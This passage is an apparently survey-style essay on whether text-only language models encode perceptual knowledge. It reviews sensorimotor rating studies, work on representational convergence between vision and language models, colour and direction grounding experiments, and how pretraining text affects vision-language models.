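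GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images, including size and training text, and too little has been published about them to separate these influences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their analysis is still better than a plain comparison of two models, because a general improvement should help with taste as well as vision.

But their result could also arise because GPT-3.5 scored low on several visual features to begin with and had more room to improve. The line is fitted to only 18 points, and one of them, vision, is perfectly associated with vision by definition.

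Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as support for their conclusion that language models struggle with sensation and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so if it also matches GPT-4 on the visual features, a model does not need images to reach GPT-4's scores on those features.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) are more accepting in their published commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*. They agree that language alone gives impoverished representations of highly embodied concepts and that images enrich them. They also ask how much sensory experience language itself carries. If it carries a lot, they note, the boundary between linguistic and embodied knowledge blurs, and researchers need to find out when models with sensory input do better than text-only ones. They suggest testing whether hearing and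 smell add anything beyond text and vision.

Later ratings do not show a consistent benefit from images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on 3,611 Lancaster words. The last column of the table is the average correlation between two groups of ten people.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
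|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o accepts sound and video as well as images, but it did much worse than GPT-4 on vision. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, but it did no better on vision than the text-only GPT-3.5. The two larger models generally did better than the two smaller ones, so size or the quality of training on text may matter more than images.

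Lee and colleagues treat GPT-4 and GPT-4o as similar in scale, but they may not be. OpenAI charged a twelfth as much for GPT-4o's input as for GPT-4's, so GPT-4o could be a much smaller model. A convincing test would need models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

None of these models had any sensory input for smell or taste, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with people on those senses about as well as one group of ten people agreed with another. A model can therefore score well for a sense without any data from it, so a high score for vision is weak evidence that the model learned from pictures.

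The models' errors suggest that they rate a word partly by the things associated with it. People rated "vineyard" as mostly visual, with a little smell. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated it just as high for vision, but also high for smell and moderate for taste and touch. When asked to explain the taste rating, a model mentioned grapes and wine. The models also rated "clothier" high for touch because a clothier handles fabric, and "nostril" high for smell, although people seldom experience a nostril by smelling it. In 154 of the 204 largest disagreements about particular senses, the models' rating was higher than people's.

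Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's ratings may sometimes reflect sensory qualities that people overlook, such as the smell of a vineyard. That may be true of vineyards, but the norms record what people say they experience. A model that adds every sensation associated with a word has learned the associations but not which of those sensations people would notice.

### Training on the ratings themselves

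A model might encode much about sensation and still use the rating scale badly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The RSA correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

Training on Dutch words raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch norms cover only the senses, but this training also raised the correlation for the model's ratings of actions from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception helped little and did not improve the ratings for five of the 11 features.

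Wu and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that training reorganised the model's representations, but they compared only its ratings before and after training, not its activations. A simpler explanation is that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and learned how people use the scale. After training, it rated "shouter" highly for hearing and the mouth. The model could not have learned what a shouter does from ratings of other words, so it had presumably learned this in its original training. The poor result from multiple-choice questions fits this explanation, since answering them gives no practice in using a rating scale.

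The same experiment shows how much scores can depend on the test. Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Lee and colleagues had measured 0.33 with the same version of the model, but with a different prompt and selection of Lancaster words. Low scores for models without extra training, including those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, may therefore understate what the models have learned.

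Static embeddings are a cleaner test of what text contains, because they involve no images, no prompts and no risk that a model has memorised the norms. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected new ratings of Mandarin words from native speakers. They then used word vectors that Tencent had trained on Chinese web pages and news to predict the ratings of held-out words, with one regression for each of the 11 features.

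The regression's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average. It predicted a taste rating of 3.0 for "breakfast", which people had rated 4.5, and an interoception rating of 3.6 for a word meaning "longing", which people had rated 4.2. A representational similarity analysis across all the features gave a correlation of 0.54, so the vectors also capture some of the relations between words.

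Vision was the easiest feature to predict, at 0.78, and taste the hardest, at 0.39. The result for vision partly answers Ciaccio and Rinaldi's question, because it shows that ordinary writing contains much of the information needed to rate words for vision. Taste scored low partly because people rated more than 80 per cent of the words below 1 for taste, and the order of words within that narrow range is hard to predict.

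However, the regression learned from the correct answers for other words, as a linear probe does, so it does not show that a language model would use this information without help.

### What models mention without being asked

A rating question names the sense or body part for the model to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models a task without this hint. It repeated two psychology experiments in which people read an abstract word and list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. The word "art", for example, might make a person think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

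In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues had each model list four properties for each of 293 words, and repeated this ten times. Another language model sorted the answers into sensorimotor properties, emotions and internal states, social properties, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers then correlated, across the words, how often a model used it with how often the human group did.

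The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In the second experiment, which used other words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's. The results hardly changed when Chlapanis and colleagues sorted some of the answers by hand.

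The same models did far better when asked for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 features, such as colour, emotion and self-motion, the best model scored 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but do not draw on it as people do when they answer freely. They doubt that larger models or more training on text will close the gap.

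It is less clear that a lack of sensory input causes the gap. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all accept images, showed the same gap. The largest shortfall was in emotions and internal states, which pictures show only indirectly. Developers also train chat models to give informative answers, which could favour definitions over feelings regardless of what the models know.

The comparison with people also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human figure of 0.97 compares averages over many people, whereas ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. A single person's lists would probably match the group average much less well. The first experiment also compared people's answers to German words with the models' answers to English translations, although the second experiment found a similar gap.

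Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. For most of the rated dimensions, they found a feature whose strength had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. When they fixed a sensory feature at a high value in the smaller model, the proportion of sensorimotor properties in its lists rose by about 5 percentage points. Doing the same with a social feature raised the proportion of social properties by about 15 points. These features can therefore influence what the model lists, but the experiment does not show how much they contribute when the model answers normally.

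## Do text models and vision models arrange things alike?

Vision models, like people's ratings, can serve as a standard for judging what a text-only model has learned about the physical world. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from uncaptioned photographs alone and computes a vector for any photograph. If a text-only model's vectors for captions show the same pattern of similarities as DINOv2's vectors for the matching photographs, then the two models have learned similar relational structure from different kinds of data.

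In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that text and vision models are already coming to arrange things alike, and will do so more as they improve. They treat text and images as two projections of one world, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. They argue that a model has to learn about that world to become good enough at predicting either one, so all good models should converge on a single statistical model of reality.

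If so, the kind of data a system learns from matters little in the long run. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) observe that supporters of learning from language alone have used the hypothesis to support their approach, since text is the most convenient data to use. Koepke and colleagues think the evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than those supporters suggest.

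### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into one photograph, and a writer turns it into one sentence. Different events never produce the same photograph or sentence.

Suppose that in this world rainbows occur near rain three times as often as chance predicts. Then photographs of rainbows occur near photographs of rain three times as often as chance predicts, and the same is true of sentences about them. The PMI of rain and rainbows is log 3, or 1.10, for both photographs and sentences.

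Now suppose that a model learns to tell whether two observations came from nearby moments or from random ones. If the model learns this perfectly, the dot product of its vectors for observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. Since the PMI is the same for photographs and sentences, a model trained only on photographs and another trained only on sentences end up with the same similarities, up to that constant.

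Huh and colleagues add three informal reasons to expect something similar from real models. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for only a few, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones.

The weakest assumption is that each event has its own photograph and its own sentence. "A small bird on a branch" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that when two kinds of data contain different information, models will align only up to a limit set by what the data share. The argument also depends on people writing about events in proportion to how often they happen, but people write far more about plane crashes than about safe landings.

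Huh and colleagues ran a small test of the argument using colour. They computed how often colours occur together in a set of small photographs and used the PMI to arrange the colours in space. The result looked roughly like both CIELAB and the arrangement they got from language models. This is encouraging, but photographs and text may produce similar arrangements for different reasons. Neighbouring colours in a photograph are often similar because light and shade change gradually across a surface, which has nothing to do with how people use colour words.

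### Counting shared neighbours

To compare real models, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take 1,000 photographs with their captions. For each photograph, find the k other photographs whose vectors are most similar to its own in the vision model. Then do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items appear in both lists:

score = average over all pairs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

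Suppose k is 10 and one of the photographs shows a lighthouse. The vision model picks out ten other photographs, and the language model picks out ten other captions. Two of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, so the lighthouse scores 0.2. Two identical arrangements would score 1. If the lists were unrelated, the expected score would be about 0.01, because each of the ten captions would have a 10 in 999 chance of matching.

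Huh and colleagues tested many models on 1,024 photographs and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with language models. The overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained together with a text encoder on images and their captions. In a separate test, more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

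But the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that 16% of neighbours matched. That is 16 times the chance level and still far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is due to noise or a major difference between the models.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, larger models have longer activations, which can inflate these scores just as they can inflate a probe's score. With 8,192 numbers per activation and only 1,024 captions, some patterns match by chance. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so a language model with 40 layers and a vision model with 24 produce 960 scores,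 the best of which may be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to see how high a score can get by luck. If 95 per cent of the shuffled scores are below 0.40 and the real score is 0.55, the corrected score is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.25.

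They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models from the families in the original experiment. For centred kernel alignment, the whole-table comparison that Loyola and colleagues used for colour descriptions, the correlation with language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. That score needs little correction because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, does not depend on the length of the activations.

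Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. For example, the same photographs may be closest to the lighthouse in both models, but how much closer they are than the rest may differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that a model's performance is linked to its alignment only on the nearest-neighbour score.

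But the correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the best score possible by chance depends on how many directions the activations use, so subtracting it can erase a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so neither figure is precise, but a change of sign suggests a problem with the method. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. So it is still uncertain whether the overall arrangements are converging.

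### Broad categories and fine detail

An item's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the test. If 1,024 photographs include only a dozen cars, any two cars will probably be close together in both models. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same model of car. The same car can then have different neighbours in the two models, though both sets are reasonable.

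Koepke and colleagues took the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, using DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama-3B.

| Pairs in the collection | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even 0.008 is far above chance in a collection of this size, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph.

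Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from making the test stricter, because the ten closest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten closest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues' own results fit this. When they used the closest 1 per cent of items, however large the collection was, the score stayed about the same. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original experiment measured agreement about broad categories.

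Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the stricter test doesn't always produce such low scores. Text and vision models therefore agree much less about fine detail than two models of the same kind do. This comparison puts the language model at a slight disadvantage, because two vision models receive the same pixels, whereas a short caption usually leaves out the pose of the car.

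To make up for this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer descriptions improved the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. In an RSA over all the photographs, vision and language models correlated 51 to 58 per cent as strongly as two vision models did. They conclude that each kind of model organises fine detail in its own way, and that neither richer captions nor stronger language models close the gap.

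One of their results does not fit this conclusion well. When they compared only photographs within the same category, language and vision models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other. If fine detail were the main problem, agreement should have been lower within categories than across the whole collection. Given long descriptions of photographs of the same kind of animal or object, language models can apparently work out a good deal about which ones look alike.

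### Do stronger language models still align better?

The hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original experiment. They measured the quality of the newer models with tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. On all four, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the newer models' average did. The original trend partly continued when they measured quality by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

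The captions may be part of the reason. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. With the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe the photograph poorly, the correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.46. With DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful, long descriptions written by people, it was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions may matter more than their length.

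With only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that the trend exists in newer models than that captions explain why it is weak elsewhere. It also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so its results are about broad categories. On DOCCI, alignment was strongly correlated with scores on the science test but not significantly with arithmetic, which makes sense because photographs contain little that would help with it.

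Herbst and colleagues also looked for reference points to help interpret the scores. With good captions, the best pairings of a vision model and a text model scored just above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. CLIP and a similar system, SigLIP 2, scored below 0.3 even though their developers had trained the image and text parts together. However, the text parts of these two systems accept only 77 and 64 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split long captions and average the results, which may have lowered the scores.

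As with colour, the shared structure lies in a small part of each model's activations. On the Wikipedia captions, about 100 dimensions captured most of it, while the full activations have 1,536 to 5,120.

### Is the mismatch in the data or the training?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no amount of scale will remove the mismatch, because photographs and captions contain different information. In one example, two photographs of city scenes have a similarity of 0.96 in a vision model, but their captions have a similarity of 0.44 in a text model. One caption mentions red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire at night. In another example, both captions describe a small bird on a branch and have a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs have a similarity of −0.06.

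To measure this across a whole dataset, they compared the similarity of each pair of photographs with the similarity of the two captions. The typical difference between a vision model and a text model was about three times as large as between two models of the same kind. But DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, which both process photographs, differed more than three times as much as DINOv3 and the text model. The measure compares raw similarities, so it probably penalises a model whose similarities are generally high, even if it ranks the pairs in the same order as the other model. It therefore cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from the data.

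Their second test used analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In a model that encodes this analogy, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Gideoni and colleagues prove that if an analogy holds exactly in one model but not in the other, no linear map can match all the concepts. To get a vision model's vector for each of 746 concepts, they averaged its vectors for several photographs of that concept. The right answer was among the ten concepts closest to the result more than 75 per cent of the time in every text model, but less than 45 per cent of the time in every vision model.

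This shows that the two kinds of model differ, but not that text lacks visual information. Many of the analogies involve countries and other things that photographs can hardly show. For example, a photograph of France doesn't show that Paris is its capital. In these cases, the vision model lacks information that the text model has.

Visual details that captions leave out matter more for what text can teach. Gideoni and colleagues point out that captioning a plain green picture as "green" loses the exact shade, and no later processing can recover it from the caption. But a writer could give the shade as a hex code, so the limit comes from what people choose to write, and longer descriptions can preserve more. Gideoni and colleagues also report that a vision-language model often failed to name things missing from its paired training data, even though its vision and language parts had each learned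 them.

Training also affects alignment. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give two views of the same thing similar vectors while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. LeCun proposed JEPAs and has long argued that language alone is not enough for real understanding.

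Their main theorem gives conditions that guarantee convergence in an idealised world. Suppose one model learns from pairs of photographs of the same scene and another from pairs of descriptions of the same scene. If both sets of pairs connect the same scenes, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation, the two models learn the same vectors up to a rotation. As with the hexagon of hues, the structure alone does not determine the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that matched examples determine it if they are sufficiently varied and there are as many of them as the vectors have dimensions.

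The choice of pairs matters because two people's descriptions of a scene have little in common except the scene. Two parts of one description also share an author and a style, so a model trained on them uses some of its dimensions for wording. Next-token prediction has the same problem because it learns from pairing the beginning of a document with its continuation. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their proofs do not strictly cover next-token prediction, so they tested it experimentally.

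Three small text models were trained on descriptions of 940 million web images and compared with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test. None of the three was trained on any images.

| Text model | Parameters | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA, two altered copies of one description | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
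| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The model trained on different descriptions needed 21.6 million training samples to match what next-token prediction achieved with 900 million. It also beat language models more than 600 times its size.

The result depends on images more than it first appears, because image-captioning software wrote most of the descriptions, and what that software detects may have shaped the text. When Balestriero and LeCun used Flickr photographs, each with five captions written by people, training on different captions of the same photograph still gave a score of 0.232, compared with 0.122 for next-token prediction. But this method requires knowing which captions belong to the same photograph, and ordinary text rarely comes with that information. The 0.184 in the table is an average that excludes a run with a different training setting,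 which scored 0.121. Including that run lowers the average to 0.168, still above the large language models.

These experiments suggest that the low scores of ordinary language models come partly from how they learn. Text can contain some structure that vision models find but next-token prediction doesn't capture, at least when the text describes what is visible.

### Asking a model to see

A prompt can also raise alignment without further training. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) tested prompts that told text-only models to "see" or "hear" what a caption described. Telling the models to see brought their activations closer to those of a vision model, and telling them to hear brought their activations closer to those of an audio model. The paper suggests that the prompt leads a model to predict text as if it had visual or auditory evidence.

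The prompt contains no information about the photograph, so the improvement must come from what the model has already learned. The model might fill in likely details, such as orange light, dark masts and reflections on water for "fishing boats at sunset". Alternatively, the prompt might make the model give less weight to parts of the caption that have no visual counterpart, such as dates and names. In either case, a plain caption does not elicit all the relevant structure that a text-only model has.

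A model fills in typical details, which may not match a particular photograph. If the caption mentions a London bus, the model can fill in that the bus is red, which usually helps. An experiment with unusual photographs, such as one of a green bus captioned only "a London bus", could test whether the prompt works by adding typical details or only by reducing the influence of names and dates. The prompt should lower the agreement on colour for those photographs only if it adds typical details.

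### What shared neighbours show about perception

In all these experiments, a person or a vision system has already looked at the photograph and chosen what the caption mentions. A photograph of a dog on a beach contains many details of light, texture and position, but the caption usually says only something like "a dog runs on the beach". The language model then only has to recognise that this caption resembles other captions about dogs and beaches. People often name categories that look different from one another, so a vision model will tend to group the photographs similarly.

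Agreement between text and vision models takes some learning, since Balestriero and LeCun found that an untrained text encoder scored exactly at chance on the Flickr captions. But much of the agreement could come from knowing which words have similar meanings, without any knowledge of how things look. The average of each caption's static embeddings would be a good baseline, because static embeddings did surprisingly well in the tests of colour and geography. Only agreement beyond that baseline would show that a language model's later layers add something.

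A more direct test of perceptual knowledge would use things that look alike but that people seldom mention together. A basketball and a pumpkin are both round, orange and ribbed, but people associate one with sport and the other with autumn. If a text-only model places "a pumpkin on a doorstep" closer to "a basketball on a doorstep" than to "a football on a doorstep", it has used knowledge of appearance that the captions do not state. In a collection of ordinary captions, which ones a model places closest together rarely depends on such knowledge.

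Some critics also object to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects this explanation, because the world is not a representation and so representations could not converge on it. Models might instead share structure because people made all of their data. People choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and they tend to choose the same things.

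Similarity scores also cannot show what an activation represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state becomes active for horses and for cows on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. The correlations fit both readings. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which could show, for example, whether it treats its response to the cow as an error.

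The evidence so far suggests that text-only models sort people's descriptions of scenes into many of the same broad categories as vision models sort the photographs. When the descriptions are detailed, text-only models also recover some finer distinctions. Images from a camera could connect this relational structure to the things described, but the similarity alone does not show how much of the structure comes from knowing what things look like.

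## Connecting a text-trained model to colours, images and robots

A vision model and a text-only model can group the same scenes in similar ways without being connected. Researchers can connect a text-only model to colours or directions by showing it which words go with a few of them, or to images by training a small network that turns them into vectors the model can take as input. If this takes little new data, the model probably learned much of the structure from text, provided any added network is too simple to have learned that structure itself.

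### A few colours and directions

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, put their examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For directions, they built small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character showed the meaning of a word such as "left" or "northeast". They gave the model examples for some of these words, then tested it on grids that called for others. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the smaller models could not extend the pattern to new words. GPT-3, the largest model tested, could, and its mistakes were understandable.

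Researchers gave GPT-3 sixty RGB codes with their colour names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange. An RGB code is a hex code written in ordinary numbers. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum, and GPT-3 then had to name colours in another part from their codes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the right name was among its three most likely answers 36 per cent of the time.

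GPT-3 had surely read tables of colour codes, so it might have been reciting them. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also tested it in a rotated world, where every name moves to a new code but the distances between colours stay the same. One way to rotate RGB space is to shift each number one place to the right:

| Colour | Usual code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Red | [255, 0, 0] | [0, 255, 0] |
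| Orange | [255, 165, 0] | [0, 255, 165] |
| Blue | [0, 0, 255] | [255, 0, 0] |

In the rotated world, the right answer for [255, 0, 0] is "blue", but a model that relies on memorised codes will answer "red". If a model has learned how colours relate to each other, it can use the examples to work out how the space has been rotated. GPT-3 did as well in the rotated world as in the normal one.

In random worlds, the opposite control, each colour name gets an arbitrary code. Red may end up beside turquoise and far from orange, so examples of some colours don't help a model place the others. A model that relies on relational structure should therefore score as well in a rotated world as in the original, but poorly in a random one.

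*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes the colour result to suggest that GPT-3's colour terms have almost the same geometry as RGB space. A score of 36 per cent seems too low for "almost", although it is well above what guessing among many colour names would give. The rotated test also doesn't show where the structure comes from. A model that had memorised the usual colour codes could detect that the numbers had shifted, undo the shift and look up the answer. It would then have anchored a table of measurements rather than anything learned from how people talk about colour.

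Using a familiar structure in an unfamiliar orientation is also harder for language models than these results imply. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested whether models could give the coordinates of objects described by compass directions, using both the usual axes and swapped, rotated or scrambled ones. Across its tasks, which also included arithmetic and programming, models did much worse when the usual conventions were changed.

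### One linear map from images to words

RGB codes and character grids are themselves text. Merullo and colleagues connected a language model to real photographs in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They used GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, and an image encoder, a vision model that turns an image into vectors. They froze the language model, meaning that its weights could not change, and trained only a matrix P between the two:

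e = P h

Here h is a vector from the encoder, and e is a vector of the same length as a word's embedding. GPT-J receives several vectors like e in place of words and generates a caption. Training adjusts P until the captions match those people wrote.

A linear map can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's vectors, so it cannot learn to recognise a dog. If GPT-J writes "a dog on a beach", the encoder must already separate dogs from other things, and the directions that separate them must correspond in a simple way to directions GPT-J uses for words.

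The quality of the captions depended on how the image encoder had been trained. CLIP was trained on images with full captions, NF-ResNet on images with category labels, and BEIT on images alone. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, about equally well. The encoders trained with words were better at conveying the exact category, such as hippo or elephant, which led to much better captions.

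BEIT is the most informative of the three for this question because it was trained without language. CLIP's vectors already reflect how people describe images, so a linear map from CLIP to GPT-J partly connects one product of language to another. A linear map from BEIT's vectors still conveyed visual properties to GPT-J. Some of the structure that photographs and text share is therefore simple enough for a linear map to connect, and much of it concerns what things look like more than what they are called.

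Fitting a matrix can still take a lot of data. If the encoder's vectors have 1,000 numbers and the language model's have 4,000, P has four million weights. In the idealised setting that Balestriero and LeCun studied, the minimum number of matched examples equals the number of dimensions, or about a thousand here. Real structures match only roughly, so fitting one in practice takes far more examples. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which also trains a linear map between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, used 595,000 captioned images in its first stage alone. That is still a small amount compared with the text used to train a language model.

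### Which texts prepare a model for images

GPT-J can't show which kinds of text help with vision, because its developers chose its training text for other purposes. To find out, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments with models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and text from 16 sources, including code, law, food and literature. The experiments took 500,000 GPU-hours.

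Each model learned from text alone before Han and colleagues connected it to an image encoder in two stages. They first trained a small network on a million captioned images, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions and answers, 2 million of which came with images. They tested it on 16 sets of questions about images, in four groups: general questions, questions that need knowledge such as science or mathematics, questions that involve reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions on topics such as depth, counting and position.

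Larger models and more training text generally gave better results, but the gains varied with the task and the model's size. Performance on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On the vision-centric questions, the largest models gained most from extra training text, while small ones soon stopped improving.

To compare sources, they trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that scored best on vision-centric questions, all above 42 per cent, were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about the arts or food, which describes how things look. The result for code is surprising because a classifier found descriptions of visible things in under 4 per cent of it, compared with about a third of literature.

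Han and colleagues then varied the proportions. Scores rose as they increased the share of text containing reasoning, up to about 75 per cent. A small amount of text describing the visual world also helped, but adding more did little. The best mixture for questions about images had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description.

They conclude that text gives a model two separate abilities, visual reasoning and perception. Visual reasoning comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic text. It improved with more such text with all three image encoders they tested, including two that had learned from images without words. Perception depends more on the encoder and on the later training with images. It comes from no particular kind of text, though broad web pages helped most, especially with recognising small and medium-sized objects.

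The conclusion is plausible, but the effects behind it are small. Across all the mixtures of reasoning and visual text, the average score ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent. All the runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to know how much of that two-point range is due to chance. The separation into two abilities rests partly on correlations of 0.37 and 0.33 between groups of questions. Removing instructions about perception hurt performance more than removing those about reasoning, but there were three times as many perception instructions to remove.

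The result of their largest test doesn't fit the theory well. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one on a mix of data suited to ordinary language tasks and the other on a mix with more code, mathematics and academic text.

| Questions about images | Ordinary mixture | More reasoning text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 | +2.7 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 | +0.7 |
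| Text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | +2.1 |
| Vision-centric | 46.3 | 46.6 | +0.3 |

The gains were smallest for knowledge and vision-centric questions, which Han and colleagues treat as the ones that need visual reasoning. If reasoning text mainly improved visual reasoning, those gains should have been the largest. The second model was also better at predicting text, so it may simply have been a better model overall.

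The strongest claim is that reasoning learned from text transfers directly to images. When Han and colleagues asked for explanations, the model trained only on reasoning about code wrote six times as much as one trained without any. Another language model judged only 9.5 per cent of its explanations sound, compared with 4.5 per cent for the model trained without reasoning about code. The longer explanations may also just imitate the style of code.

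It is also unclear why code helps. Han and colleagues suggest that it helps because code and images are both highly structured. Code also contains drawing commands, page layouts and coordinates, which teach something about position and shape, though a classifier looking for descriptions of objects would mostly miss them. An experiment that removed only the drawing and layout code from the training text could tell these explanations apart.

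### How much of the score comes from the image

Models can answer many questions about an image without seeing it, such as what colour a banana is, and multiple-choice options often contain unintended clues. Han and colleagues showed the effect of this by adding a stage of training on the questions with the images removed. This raised the later scores of both large models by 0.9 points on average, not much less than the 1.3 points gained from the better mixture of text. Scores for reading text and charts, where guessing is hardest, went down.

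In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly by testing each system with and without the image. They connected the encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, the large text-only model described earlier, and kept GLM-5.2 frozen. The adapter between them had about 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of GLM-5.2's size.

Training used 131,072 conversations about images, written by another model that could process images, followed by 16,384 mathematics problems that GLM-5.2 received only as pictures of the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, contain university-level questions with figures. BLINK tests visual skills such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera.

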